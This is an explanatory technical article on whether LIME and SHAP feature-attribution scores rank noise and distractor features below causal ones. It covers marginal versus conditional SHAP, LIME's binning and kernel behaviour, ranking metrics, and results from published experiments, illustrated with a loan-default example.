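# Do LIME and SHAP rank irrelevant features below causal ones?

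## How do LIME and SHAP score features, and when is a feature irrelevant?

LIME and SHAP are algorithms for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Many of these models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are black boxes, meaning that a user can see the input and output but cannot follow the computation in between. LIME and SHAP give each *feature*, or input variable, a number for its contribution to a prediction. Methods that do this are called *feature attribution* methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

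Users often care more about how features rank than about their exact scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the example of a scientist who predicts disease risk from a patient's genes and picks the top-ranked genes for further study. People also use the bottom of the ranking to decide which features to discard.

Suppose a bank has trained a model on past loans to predict whether a borrower will default. An analyst runs SHAP on a few thousand applications, averages the size of each feature's scores, and gets this ranking:

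| Feature | Average size of score (percentage points of predicted risk) |
|---|---|
| Income | 6.1 |
| Existing debt | 5.8 |
| Missed payments | 3.9 |
| Last digit of the application number | 0.9 |
| Rent | 0.7 |

The analyst wants a shorter application form and asks whether the bottom two features can be dropped. Suppose also that high rent causes some borrowers to default, while the last digit is random. The list then ranks a meaningless digit above a cause, and an analyst who drops only the lowest-ranked feature will mistakenly drop rent and keep the digit.

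Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, report that practitioners, especially in the sciences, commonly average SHAP scores as the analyst does and discard the features with low averages. Under their strict test, a feature is safe to discard only if the model gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in that feature. A low score does not guarantee this. For data lying in a ring, they constructed a function of two features whose output varies with the first feature, although that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring.

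### LIME: a linear model fitted near one input

LIME explains one prediction at a time. For a single loan applicant it goes through four steps.

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's data, changing some features and leaving others alone.
2. It feeds every copy to the model and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between the applicant $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
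4. It fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs of the black box $f$, minimising the weighted squared error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$. Here $z'$ is a simplified version of the copy, a row of ones and zeros.

LIME's scores are the coefficients of the linear model. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. They then refit the model on those features by ordinary least squares.

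In a text, a one can mean that a word is present and a zero that it is absent, but numbers in a table have no such obvious coding. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what the software does by default. It divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For each altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature, draws a value inside that bin, and records a one if the bin is the applicant's own and a zero otherwise. A LIME score for debt is therefore a score for "debt between these two amounts", and two applicants who fall into the same bins on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

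LIME also gives considerable weight to copies that differ greatly from the applicant. At the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, $\nu=\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, a copy that differs from the applicant in $k$ bins has weight $\exp(-k/(1.5d))$. With five features, a copy that differs in one bin has weight 0.88. A copy that differs in every bin has weight 0.51, regardless of the number of features. LIME draws each feature independently, so if high incomes go with high rents in the bank's files, the altered copies don't preserve that relationship, and the model has to score applicants unlike any in its training data.

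The LIME package's documentation lists further defaults: 5,000 copies per explanation, at most ten features in the result, and features sorted by decreasing absolute coefficient. The final fit uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly without setting them to zero. Goldwasser and Hooker mention two other ways to rank features with LIME, which are to multiply each coefficient by the feature's observed value or to take features in the order in which Lasso admits them. The three methods can produce different rankings.

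### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a total among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the total is the model's prediction for this applicant minus its average prediction.

A *coalition* $S$ is a set of features whose values the model has; the others are absent. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output with only the features in $S$ present, and $F$ for the set of all features. The score of feature $i$ is

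$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. As Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) explain in *Explainable AI for Trees*, a feature's score is the change in output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

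Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in other values of that feature and averages the outputs. *Marginal SHAP* draws those values from the absent features' distribution, ignoring the present features, while *conditional SHAP* draws them from the absent features' distribution given the present ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

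To work through a case by hand, suppose the bank's model uses only two features, whether income is low and whether debt is high. It predicts a default risk of 5% if neither holds, 15% for low income alone, 25% for high debt alone and 55% for both. Half of all applicants have low income, half have high debt, and the two are independent. The applicant in question has both.

With neither feature known, the output is the average of the four risks, 25%. With only income known to be low, debt may be high or not, so the output is the average of 15% and 55%, which is 35%. With only debt known to be high, it is the average of 25% and 55%, which is 40%. With both known, it is 55%. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders. Income adds 10 points if it comes first (from 25 to 35) and 15 if it comes second (from 40 to 55), so its value is 12.5. Debt adds 15 points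 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 17.5. The two values sum to 30 points, the difference between the average of 25% and this applicant's 55%.

That exact adding-up, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, is the first of three properties from which they derive the formula. The second, missingness, gives a score of zero to anything absent from the original input. The third, consistency, requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive scoring rule has all three properties. People sometimes read too much into this result. Consistency compares one feature across two models, and none of the three properties mentions the cause of the outcome. The formula contains only the model and the distribution of its inputs, not the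 outcome itself. A SHAP score can therefore reflect the causes of default only through what the model learned in training or through how the features vary together in the data.

The number of coalitions grows from 32 with five features to more than a billion with thirty, so the full sum soon becomes impractical to compute. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, estimates all the scores at once by fitting a linear model to a sample of coalitions, much as LIME does. It weights the coalitions so that the model's coefficients are Shapley values. TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values in a practical amount of time.

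### From single predictions to a ranking for the whole model

Each score so far is for one applicant. To rank features for the whole model, users commonly average the absolute values of each feature's scores over many inputs. This average is the feature's *global score*.

A global score averages the absolute values of a feature's scores, so it measures how far the feature moves predictions, regardless of direction. Taking absolute values can change the ranking. *Looking at Explainable AI Methods Through The Lens of Causality* (Ashrafi Asli, 2023) gives a toy case with two inputs and three features. Feature A scores 0.3 on one input and −0.7 on the other, B scores −0.5 and −0.1, and C scores 0.8 and −0.3. The averages of the absolute values are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.55, so C ranks first and B last. If the signs were kept, positive and negative scores would partly cancel for A and C. The averages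 would be −0.2, −0.3 and 0.25, and B's would be the largest in size.

LIME's and SHAP's global scores are on different scales, so a LIME score of 0.2 and a SHAP score of 0.1 for the same feature do not show that the methods disagree. SHAP scores for a classifier can be in units of probability. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME's coefficients are slopes per standard deviation of the feature when binning is switched off. Patel therefore compares the two methods only by rank, or after dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores in its explanation.

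A further property of global scores causes more trouble in practice, and the simplest model is enough to show it. Take a linear model $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$ with independent features. Lundberg and Lee show that the marginal SHAP score of feature $j$ is then $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. Averaging the absolute value over the data gives

$$\text{global score of } j = |w_j|\cdot E\bigl|x_j-E[x_j]\bigr| .$$

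The global score is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. Suppose each extra 100 dollars a month in rent or debt repayments adds one point to the predicted risk. If repayments differ from their mean by 400 dollars on average and rents by 100, repayments get a global score of 4 and rent gets 1, even though a dollar of either has the same effect on the prediction. Measuring rent in cents wouldn't change its score, because the coefficient would shrink by the same factor as the average distance grew. Lending in a second city with very different rents would change the score, even if the model and the effect of rent on any borrower stayed the same.

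SHAP's scores of 4 for repayment and 1 for rent correctly describe how much each feature moves the predictions among this bank's applicants. They don't mean that a dollar of rent matters a quarter as much as a dollar of repayment, but the chart has no warning against reading them that way.

LIME behaves similarly. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that on a linear model, with many altered copies, LIME's score is the coefficient times the gap between the feature's mean in the applicant's own bin and its mean over the other bins. For a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10 and cut into four bins, that gap is 10 in size for an applicant in an outer bin and 3.3 for one in an inner bin. Doubling the range doubles both. With five bins, the gap is zero in the middle bin, so the feature scores zero there whatever its coefficient. In Garreau and von Luxburg's test on a ten-feature linear model, going from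 four bins to five brought every score close to zero for an input near the centre of the data. The effect is smaller when scores are averaged over many inputs. For the evenly spread feature with a coefficient of 1, going from four bins to five lowers the global score only from 6.7 to 6.0.

### Four senses of "irrelevant"

The analyst's question, whether the last digit and the rent are irrelevant, has at least four readings.

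A feature can be irrelevant in four senses. It may be *ignored by the model*, so that changing its value never changes the output. It may be *statistically independent of the outcome*, so that knowing only its value does not change the odds of default. It may be *without causal effect on the outcome*, so that intervening to change it would make the borrower neither more nor less likely to default. Or it may be *logically unnecessary for a prediction*, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any member loses the guarantee. For example, suppose a model declines anyone who has missed payments, and also anyone who has both a low income and high debt. An applicant has missed payments, a low income and little debt. The missed payments alone guarantee the refusal, and the applicant's income and debt would not guarantee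 it without them. Income is therefore logically unnecessary to this refusal, although the model uses income.

The word *distractor* will stand for any feature that is irrelevant in the causal sense. Distractors come in several kinds:

- A *noise feature* is independent of the outcome and of every other feature, like the last digit of the application number.
- A *suppressor* is independent of the outcome but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. If reported income includes seasonal overtime that has no bearing on default, the month of application can help the model subtract it.
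- An *effect of the outcome* is something that the outcome brings about, such as calls from a debt collector after a default. Ashrafi Asli's example is an X-ray finding, which helps a doctor to detect cancer but does not cause it.

A *mediator*, by contrast, is a feature through which a cause affects the outcome, as when losing a job lowers a person's income and the low income leads to default. A mediator has its own causal effect, so it isn't a distractor, but the causes that act through it are harder to rank.

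| | Ignored by the model? | Independent of the outcome? | Without causal effect? | Logically unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise feature | Ideally, but training can fit chance patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model ignores it |
| Suppressor | Not if the model has learned to use it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model and the input |
| Effect of the outcome | Usually not | No | Yes | Depends on the model and the input |
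| Mediator | Usually not | Usually not | No | Depends on the model and the input |

Only the noise feature can be irrelevant in all four senses, and only if the model does not use it. The suppressor and the effect of the outcome help a model predict the outcome even though neither causes it. Training therefore rewards a model for using them, and a high score for either may accurately reflect that use.

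Conversely, a model may have no reason to use a feature that is a real cause. Suppose losing a job leads to two missed payments, each of which adds 3 points to the risk of default, and cuts monthly income by a thousand dollars, which adds 4 points. Ashrafi Asli computes the causal contribution of such a feature by multiplying the effects along each path and adding up the paths, so job loss contributes 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 points. But a model that already has the missed payments and the income can ignore job loss without losing accuracy, even though it is the strongest cause on the form.

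Sarpong and Commey therefore separate attribution from causal analysis. They write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that the results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state and the data rarely satisfy. The right sense of "irrelevant" therefore depends on the bank's purpose. An analyst who only wants to delete a column without disturbing the current model needs the first sense. A borrower who asks what to change to avoid default needs the third, which SHAP charts were not designed to provide.

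### Comparing a ranking with known causes

Nobody knows the true causal contributions of features in real loan data, so researchers generate their own data to check the rankings. Ashrafi Asli draws features at random, computes an outcome from them using a linear formula with known coefficients, and trains neural networks on the result. He then compares the global scores of LIME and SHAP with the features' known contributions, called the *causal baseline*.

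Two of his measures concern order. *Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of features. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same one of the two higher, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. *Reciprocal rank* looks only at the strongest cause and is one divided by the place where the explanation puts it: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third.

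Suppose the true order of the five loan features is debt, income, missed payments, rent and last digit, and the digit contributes nothing. The analyst's ranking from the start of this section gets eight of the ten feature pairs right and two wrong (income above debt, and the digit above rent), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Debt, the strongest cause, is ranked second, so the reciprocal rank is 0.5. The table compares this ranking with two other possible ones.

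| Ranking | Kendall's tau | Reciprocal rank | Causes ranked below the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments, digit, rent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Income, debt, rent, missed payments, digit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Debt, digit, income, missed payments, rent | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |

The first two rankings score the same on both measures, but one places a noise feature above a cause while the other places every cause above the noise. The third has a perfect reciprocal rank but is the worst of the three for anyone who wants to discard the digit. Tau gives a swap between two causes the same weight as a swap between a cause and a distractor, and reciprocal rank depends only on the position of one feature. An average tau of 0.8 or 0.9 over many datasets is a good sign for the overall order, but it doesn't show whether distractors stay at the bottom. Checking that requires looking at the individual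 rankings or counting the pairs in which a distractor ranks above a cause.

Several noise features at once create ties in the baseline, since all of them truly contribute zero. Ashrafi Asli gives them a common name, so that their order among themselves does not count. With four causes and two noise features there are then fourteen pairs that matter. If one noise feature climbs to third place, above two causes, tau is (12 − 2)/14, or about 0.71. (His thesis prints 0.0714 for this case, evidently a slip of the decimal point.)

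A low tau shows that the ranking doesn't match the causes, but it doesn't show why. The explanation method may describe the model's behavior incorrectly. The trained model may rely on a distractor, in which case a faithful explanation will rank that distractor high. Or both may work as intended, but the score measures something other than what the reader wants to know, as with the spread of rents.

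A wrong ranking can come from the explanation method or from the model, and telling which requires also comparing the ranking with the model's own use of its features. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) makes this comparison on data with three informative features, seven redundant ones and an adjustable amount of noise. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. When the noise was low, LIME's top three features matched the forest's own ranking much better than they matched the three informative features. The error came mostly from the forest, which relied more on the redundant features than on the informative ones. At noise settings of about 0.7 and above, the two matches converged because the redundant features had become too noisy to be useful and the forest had to rely on the informative ones.

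## Does a feature that the model ignores get a score of zero?

The simplest way to test an explanation method is to use a model that is known to ignore one of its features. Suppose the bank's programmer deletes every reference to the last digit of the application number from the model's code. If the digit still gets a high score, the explanation method is at fault, not the training. Marginal SHAP gives the digit exactly zero, and LIME gives it zero apart from sampling noise. Conditional SHAP also gives it zero, but only because the digit is independent of everything else on the form. Conditional SHAP gives a nonzero score to an ignored feature that is correlated with a used one, and that score can be higher than the score of a feature the model does use.

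### The dummy property

In game theory, a dummy is a player who adds nothing to any coalition. The Shapley value of a dummy $i$ is zero because $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, which makes every term in the Shapley formula zero.

However, the property concerns $v$, while users care about the model $f$. For them, a dummy is a feature whose value never changes the output of $f$, whatever the other features are. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a feature can be a dummy in $f$ but not in $v$, depending on how SHAP fills in the absent features.

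Marginal SHAP uses $v(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. Adding an ignored feature to $S$ replaces its random values with the applicant's actual value. The model does not react to that, and the other absent features keep the distribution they had, so $v$ stays the same. The score is exactly zero for any model, however strongly the features are correlated. (KernelSHAP can leave a small remainder when it fits its regression to only a sample of the coalitions and the model has interactions.)

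Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. It defines the value of a feature set $S$ as the model's expected output given those features, $v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. If the ignored feature is correlated with features outside $S$ that the model uses, adding it to $S$ can change the expected output, and SHAP attributes that change to the ignored feature.

### An ignored feature ranked above a used one

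Suppose a model $f=x_1+0.2\,x_3$ receives three yes/no features, where $x_1$ is high debt, $x_2$ is owning several credit cards and $x_3$ is high rent. Half of all applicants have each feature, and rent is independent of the other two. The model ignores credit cards, but 90% of applicants have either both high debt and several credit cards or neither. For an applicant with all three features, the coalitions have the following values.

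| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Debt | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cards | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Rent | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Debt, cards | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Debt, rent | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cards, rent | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| All three | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The columns differ only in the two rows where the cards are known and the debt is not. In those rows the cards raise the probability of high debt from 50% to 90%, which adds 0.4 to the expected output. The cards add 0.4 in the half of all orders where they come before debt and nothing in the other half, so their conditional score is 0.2. Debt adds 0.5 when it comes before the cards and 0.1 when it comes after, so its score is 0.3. Rent always adds 0.1. The ignored feature therefore ranks above rent, which the model uses. Marginal SHAP gives debt 0.5, cards 0 and rent 0.1.

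Conditional SHAP still ranks cards above rent after averaging over all applicants. Its global scores are 0.34 for debt, 0.20 for cards and 0.10 for rent, while marginal SHAP gives 0.50, 0 and 0.10. A weaker correlation can also reverse the order. If cards agree with debt for a share $p$ of applicants, their conditional score is $(p-0.5)/2$, which exceeds rent's 0.1 when $p$ is above 70%.

### Which version is right?

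Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they then assumed independent features, which in practice gives the marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the correct definition. They distinguish a borrower's features in the world from the numbers that someone types into the model. An analyst can type in any number of credit cards without changing the borrower's debt. To find the effect of that input, the analyst should set it and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, which is what marginal SHAP computes. The argument assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, so it does not depend on how cards and debt affect each other in the world.

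Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models with three and ten features, some with coefficients of zero. Marginal scores came much closer to the true contributions, and were most precise for the features with zero coefficients. But Janzing and colleagues defined the true contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the formula for the marginal SHAP score of a linear model. The test therefore measures how much the two versions differ and cannot show which one is right.

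Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that conditional SHAP can mislead fairness audits. If a bank must not use a certain feature and its model ignores it, conditional SHAP may still give the feature a large score and make an auditor believe that the bank broke the rule. They saw this effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. Training had set seven of the coefficients to zero, but conditional SHAP still gave those seven features non-zero scores.

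Some of this occurs because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. When no two patients share an exact value on any feature, each value matches only one patient in the data, and all ten features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore counted patients with nearly equal values as matches, but the scores then depended on how close the values had to be.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem cannot settle the dispute, because it applies to any choice of $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the theorem lacks a necessary condition. A rule that reveals the features in one fixed order has all three properties that Lundberg and Lee list, yet gives different scores from the Shapley value. To rule it out, the theorem must also require that two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.

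Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional SHAP with a fairness example in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal SHAP gave sex a global score of zero in the second network, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both. If other columns reveal a person's sex, a model can stop using the sex column and still treat men and women as differently as before, and an auditor who trusted the marginal score would clear it.

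Frye and colleagues also object that marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that never occur, where its output may be arbitrary. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from a little noise. In 1% of cases, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest model learned to detect these outliers without error. They argue that the correct explanation of an outlier gives the highest scores to the five deviating features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed far less often.

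That experiment doesn't contradict the dummy property, because the forest can use all 20 features. It also bases its correct answer on a pattern in the data, while Janzing and colleagues based theirs on the model's coefficients, so each test favors the version whose definition it assumes.

The two camps agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a score should measure the model's use of an input or the information that the input carries about the prediction. The marginal score of zero is right for an analyst who wants to delete a column without changing the model's output, and the conditional score is misleading for that purpose. But the zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether predictions differ between men and women.

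Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP answers the borrower's causal question. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) considers a model of bike rentals that uses temperature and ignores season. Season affects rentals through temperature, but marginal SHAP gives season no credit. Conditional SHAP gives season part of the credit, but it would split the credit the same way if the model used season and ignored temperature, even though changing the temperature cannot change the season. The paper therefore proposes a third version, which needs a causal graph.

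*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that requires a score of zero only if changing the feature affects neither the model's output nor the probability of the data. Credit cards would fail that condition in the example above, since applicants with high debt and few cards are rarer than applicants with high debt and many cards.

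Practice remains divided between the marginal and conditional versions. According to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), TreeSHAP implements the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside. Readers therefore need to know which version produced a SHAP chart before they treat a short bar as a sign that the model doesn't use a feature.

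### LIME: zero, apart from noise

LIME draws each feature of an altered copy independently, so an ignored feature gets no credit for the effect of a used one. Among the altered copies, the number of credit cards is unrelated to debt and therefore to the model's output, so the weighted regression gives it no slope. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that an ignored feature's coefficient approaches zero as the number of copies grows. This holds for any bounded model, linear or not, and for any kernel width (the setting that controls how fast a copy's weight falls with distance).

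*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) tested LIME on the linear model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with ten features, eight of them unused. The eight scored zero apart from sampling noise. The two used features scored about 11.4 and −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size. LIME therefore separated used from unused features, but the order of the two used ones reflected where the input lay within its bins. For linear models on text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value, which is high for words frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. A word with a coefficient of zero therefore scores zero.

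**Sampling noise.** With a finite number of copies, an ignored feature gets a small score by chance. Its size follows from the usual formula for the error of a regression coefficient. With four bins, a quarter of the $n$ copies share the applicant's bin, and the score has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac34}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the outputs that the linear fit leaves unexplained. At the default 5,000 copies this is about 3% of $\sigma$. Using more copies reduces the noise. Averaging over more applicants does not remove it from a global score, because absolute values cannot cancel. The global score of an ignored feature settles at about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

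Noise this small matters only when a used feature also scores close to zero, which can happen even if the feature is important. For a wide kernel and $p$ bins, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the score reduces to

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(E[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in the applicant's bin}]-E[f(x)]\Bigr).$$

LIME therefore misses a used feature whenever the average output in the applicant's bin equals the overall average. Suppose a model has ten independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no. It outputs 1 if exactly one of the first two is yes, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the other eight. Knowing only one of the two used features doesn't help predict the output. For an input with output 1, marginal SHAP still gives each of the two a score of 0.25 and the others zero. LIME at its default width gives each of the two about 0.033, with noise of about 0.014 on every score.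 In roughly three explanations out of ten, at least one of the eight ignored features would outrank a given used one.

A badly chosen kernel width can give a feature a score of zero even when the model is linear and uses that feature. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53 in the test with $10x_1-10x_2$, the score of $x_2$ dropped to zero while $x_1$ kept a clear score. This happened because, at that width, the weighted copies inside the input's bin had the same average $x_2$ as those outside it. This test weighted copies by their ordinary distance from the input. Garreau and von Luxburg later proved that the width has no effect on a linear model's scores under the LIME package's own weighting, which uses bins. The width still matters for other models. In their test on wine data, changing it reversed the sign of a used feature's score, so the score must pass through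 zero at some width in between.

Discretisation can hide features that the model uses, and it can also give a high score to a feature that has no influence near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree with two features on a function that was flat except for one bump. For inputs far from the bump, the first feature still got a high score if its value fell into the same bin as the bump.

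Garreau and von Luxburg's proofs do not cover the sparsity setting, which lets users limit the number of features in an explanation. If a model uses three features and the user asks for ten, the explanation also lists seven ignored features in random order. If the user asks for two, the explanation omits one of the used features, and the reader cannot tell it from an ignored one.

### Tests on models with known formulas

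Lundberg and Lee ran an early test of this kind in their 2017 paper. They explained two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only 3 of 100, and tracked one feature's score in each tree as the number of model runs grew. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than an older sampling method to approach the Shapley value, and LIME's score could settle at a different value. Because the test tracked only one feature per tree, it doesn't show where the 97 unused features ranked.

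In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ran a much larger test on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, many with unused features. One example is $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$, a model with four inputs that ignores $x_2$ and $x_3$. Since each formula is a sum, its terms are the true contributions. When two features share a term, the test compares the sum of their scores with the sum of all terms containing either one. The formulas are not trained, so every error comes from the explanation method.

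KernelSHAP came closest to the true contributions, though all methods became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME produced no explanation for a substantial share of the formulas. With many features, it succeeded only on the simpler ones, which made its average error look better than it was.

Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models with the same additive structure on real data. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the scores are proportional to the true contributions. On an additive model of Boston house prices, the average error was 0.001 for KernelSHAP and 0.709 for LIME. At a distance of 0.001, a feature with no true contribution can have a score of at most about 4.5% of the length of the score vector, while at 0.709 there is practically no limit.

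SHAPR, a package for conditional SHAP, had an error of 0.111 on the same model, worse than KernelSHAP's. This should be expected on correlated data, although it surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. They counted a feature as contributing only if it appeared in the model's formula, but conditional SHAP also credits features outside the formula that carry information about those in it.

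## Is random noise ranked below features that cause the outcome independently?

LIME and SHAP usually rank pure noise below features that each cause the outcome directly when the model was trained on thousands of examples with only a few features. The ranking becomes unreliable when there are many noise features and few examples, when the outcome is largely random, or when the model has failed to learn one of the causes.

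The formulas in Carmichael and Scheirer's test left out some features entirely, but a trained model usually depends at least slightly on every feature. In any finite set of loans, borrowers whose application numbers end in a high digit will have defaulted slightly more or less often than the rest by chance, and training can give that digit a small weight. In a linear regression on $n$ examples, the weight of a noise feature with a standard deviation of 1 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the outcome that the causes leave unexplained. With 8,000 examples this is about 1% of $\sigma$, which most causes exceed easily. But to rank above all the noise features, a cause needs a weight larger than the largest noise weight, which is typically about 2.7 of these standard deviations with 100 noise features and 3.4 with 1,000.

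### The Alberta experiment

For his master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Ashrafi Asli tested LIME and SHAP under conditions that he chose to suit them. He generated more than 500 datasets of 10,000 rows each, usually with fewer than thirty features. Every feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean between −1 and 1. With equal spreads, no feature can get a high global score merely because its values vary more, as debt repayments did at the bank.

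The outcome is "yes" if the weighted sum of the causes is zero or more and "no" otherwise. The formula has no random term, so a perfect model could predict every outcome. Ashrafi Asli drew most of the weights at random from a range he chose for each dataset to keep the weights from differing widely. He also added noise features. In his first causal scenario, every cause acts directly on the outcome and none affects another. The other three add confounders, effects of the outcome and mediators.

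He trained three neural networks, with one, two and five hidden layers of 100 units, on 80% of each dataset. Their average accuracy across the four scenarios was 94%, 97% and 98%, respectively. He let the networks fit the data as closely as possible so that errors in the explanations would not come from a poor model. He expressed the causal baseline and the global LIME and SHAP scores as shares that sum to one.

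In scenario one, with the two-layer network, Kendall's tau was 0.859 for LIME and 0.856 for SHAP, which means that about 7% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. Ashrafi Asli reports that noise ranked below every cause in this scenario, so the wrong pairs must be pairs of causes, whose weights he had deliberately kept close. The reciprocal rank was 0.843 for both methods. Ashrafi Asli labels these figures as coming from one dataset, but no single dataset can give a reciprocal rank of 0.843, so it must be an average. That average means the strongest cause came first in between 69% and 84% of the datasets.

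One dataset with eight causes and one noise feature shows how close the weakest causes came to the noise:

| Feature | True share | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause 1 | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.237 |
| Cause 2 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Cause 3 | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.219 |
| Cause 4 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.195 |
| Cause 5 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.090 |
| Cause 6 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Cause 7 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
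| Cause 8 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Both methods rank the noise feature last, even though the two weakest causes are only about a thirtieth as strong as the strongest. But the margin is small. LIME gave the noise feature a score of 0.007, the same as the true share of causes 7 and 8. The thesis gives only one set of scores for this dataset, so it doesn't show whether a gap of 0.004 would remain after retraining the network.

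### A strong cause with a low score

Results were much worse on a dataset with three causes and four noise features. Two of the causes had equal weight, but on all three networks both methods gave one about a quarter of the other's score.

| Cause | True share | LIME, three networks | SHAP, three networks | Logistic regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.36 to 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
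| B | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 0.24 |

Logistic regression, a much simpler model, recovered the true shares from the same data. When Ashrafi Asli applied LIME and SHAP to the logistic regression, both returned those shares exactly. The two methods also agreed closely with each other on the networks. These results suggest that the networks relied too little on cause B and that LIME and SHAP reflected this accurately.

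The symmetry of the data supports this reading. Causes A and B have the same spread and weights of the same size, so exact SHAP must give them equal global scores for any model that reproduces the true rule. A network that had learned the rule could not produce a score of 0.41 for one and 0.10 for the other.

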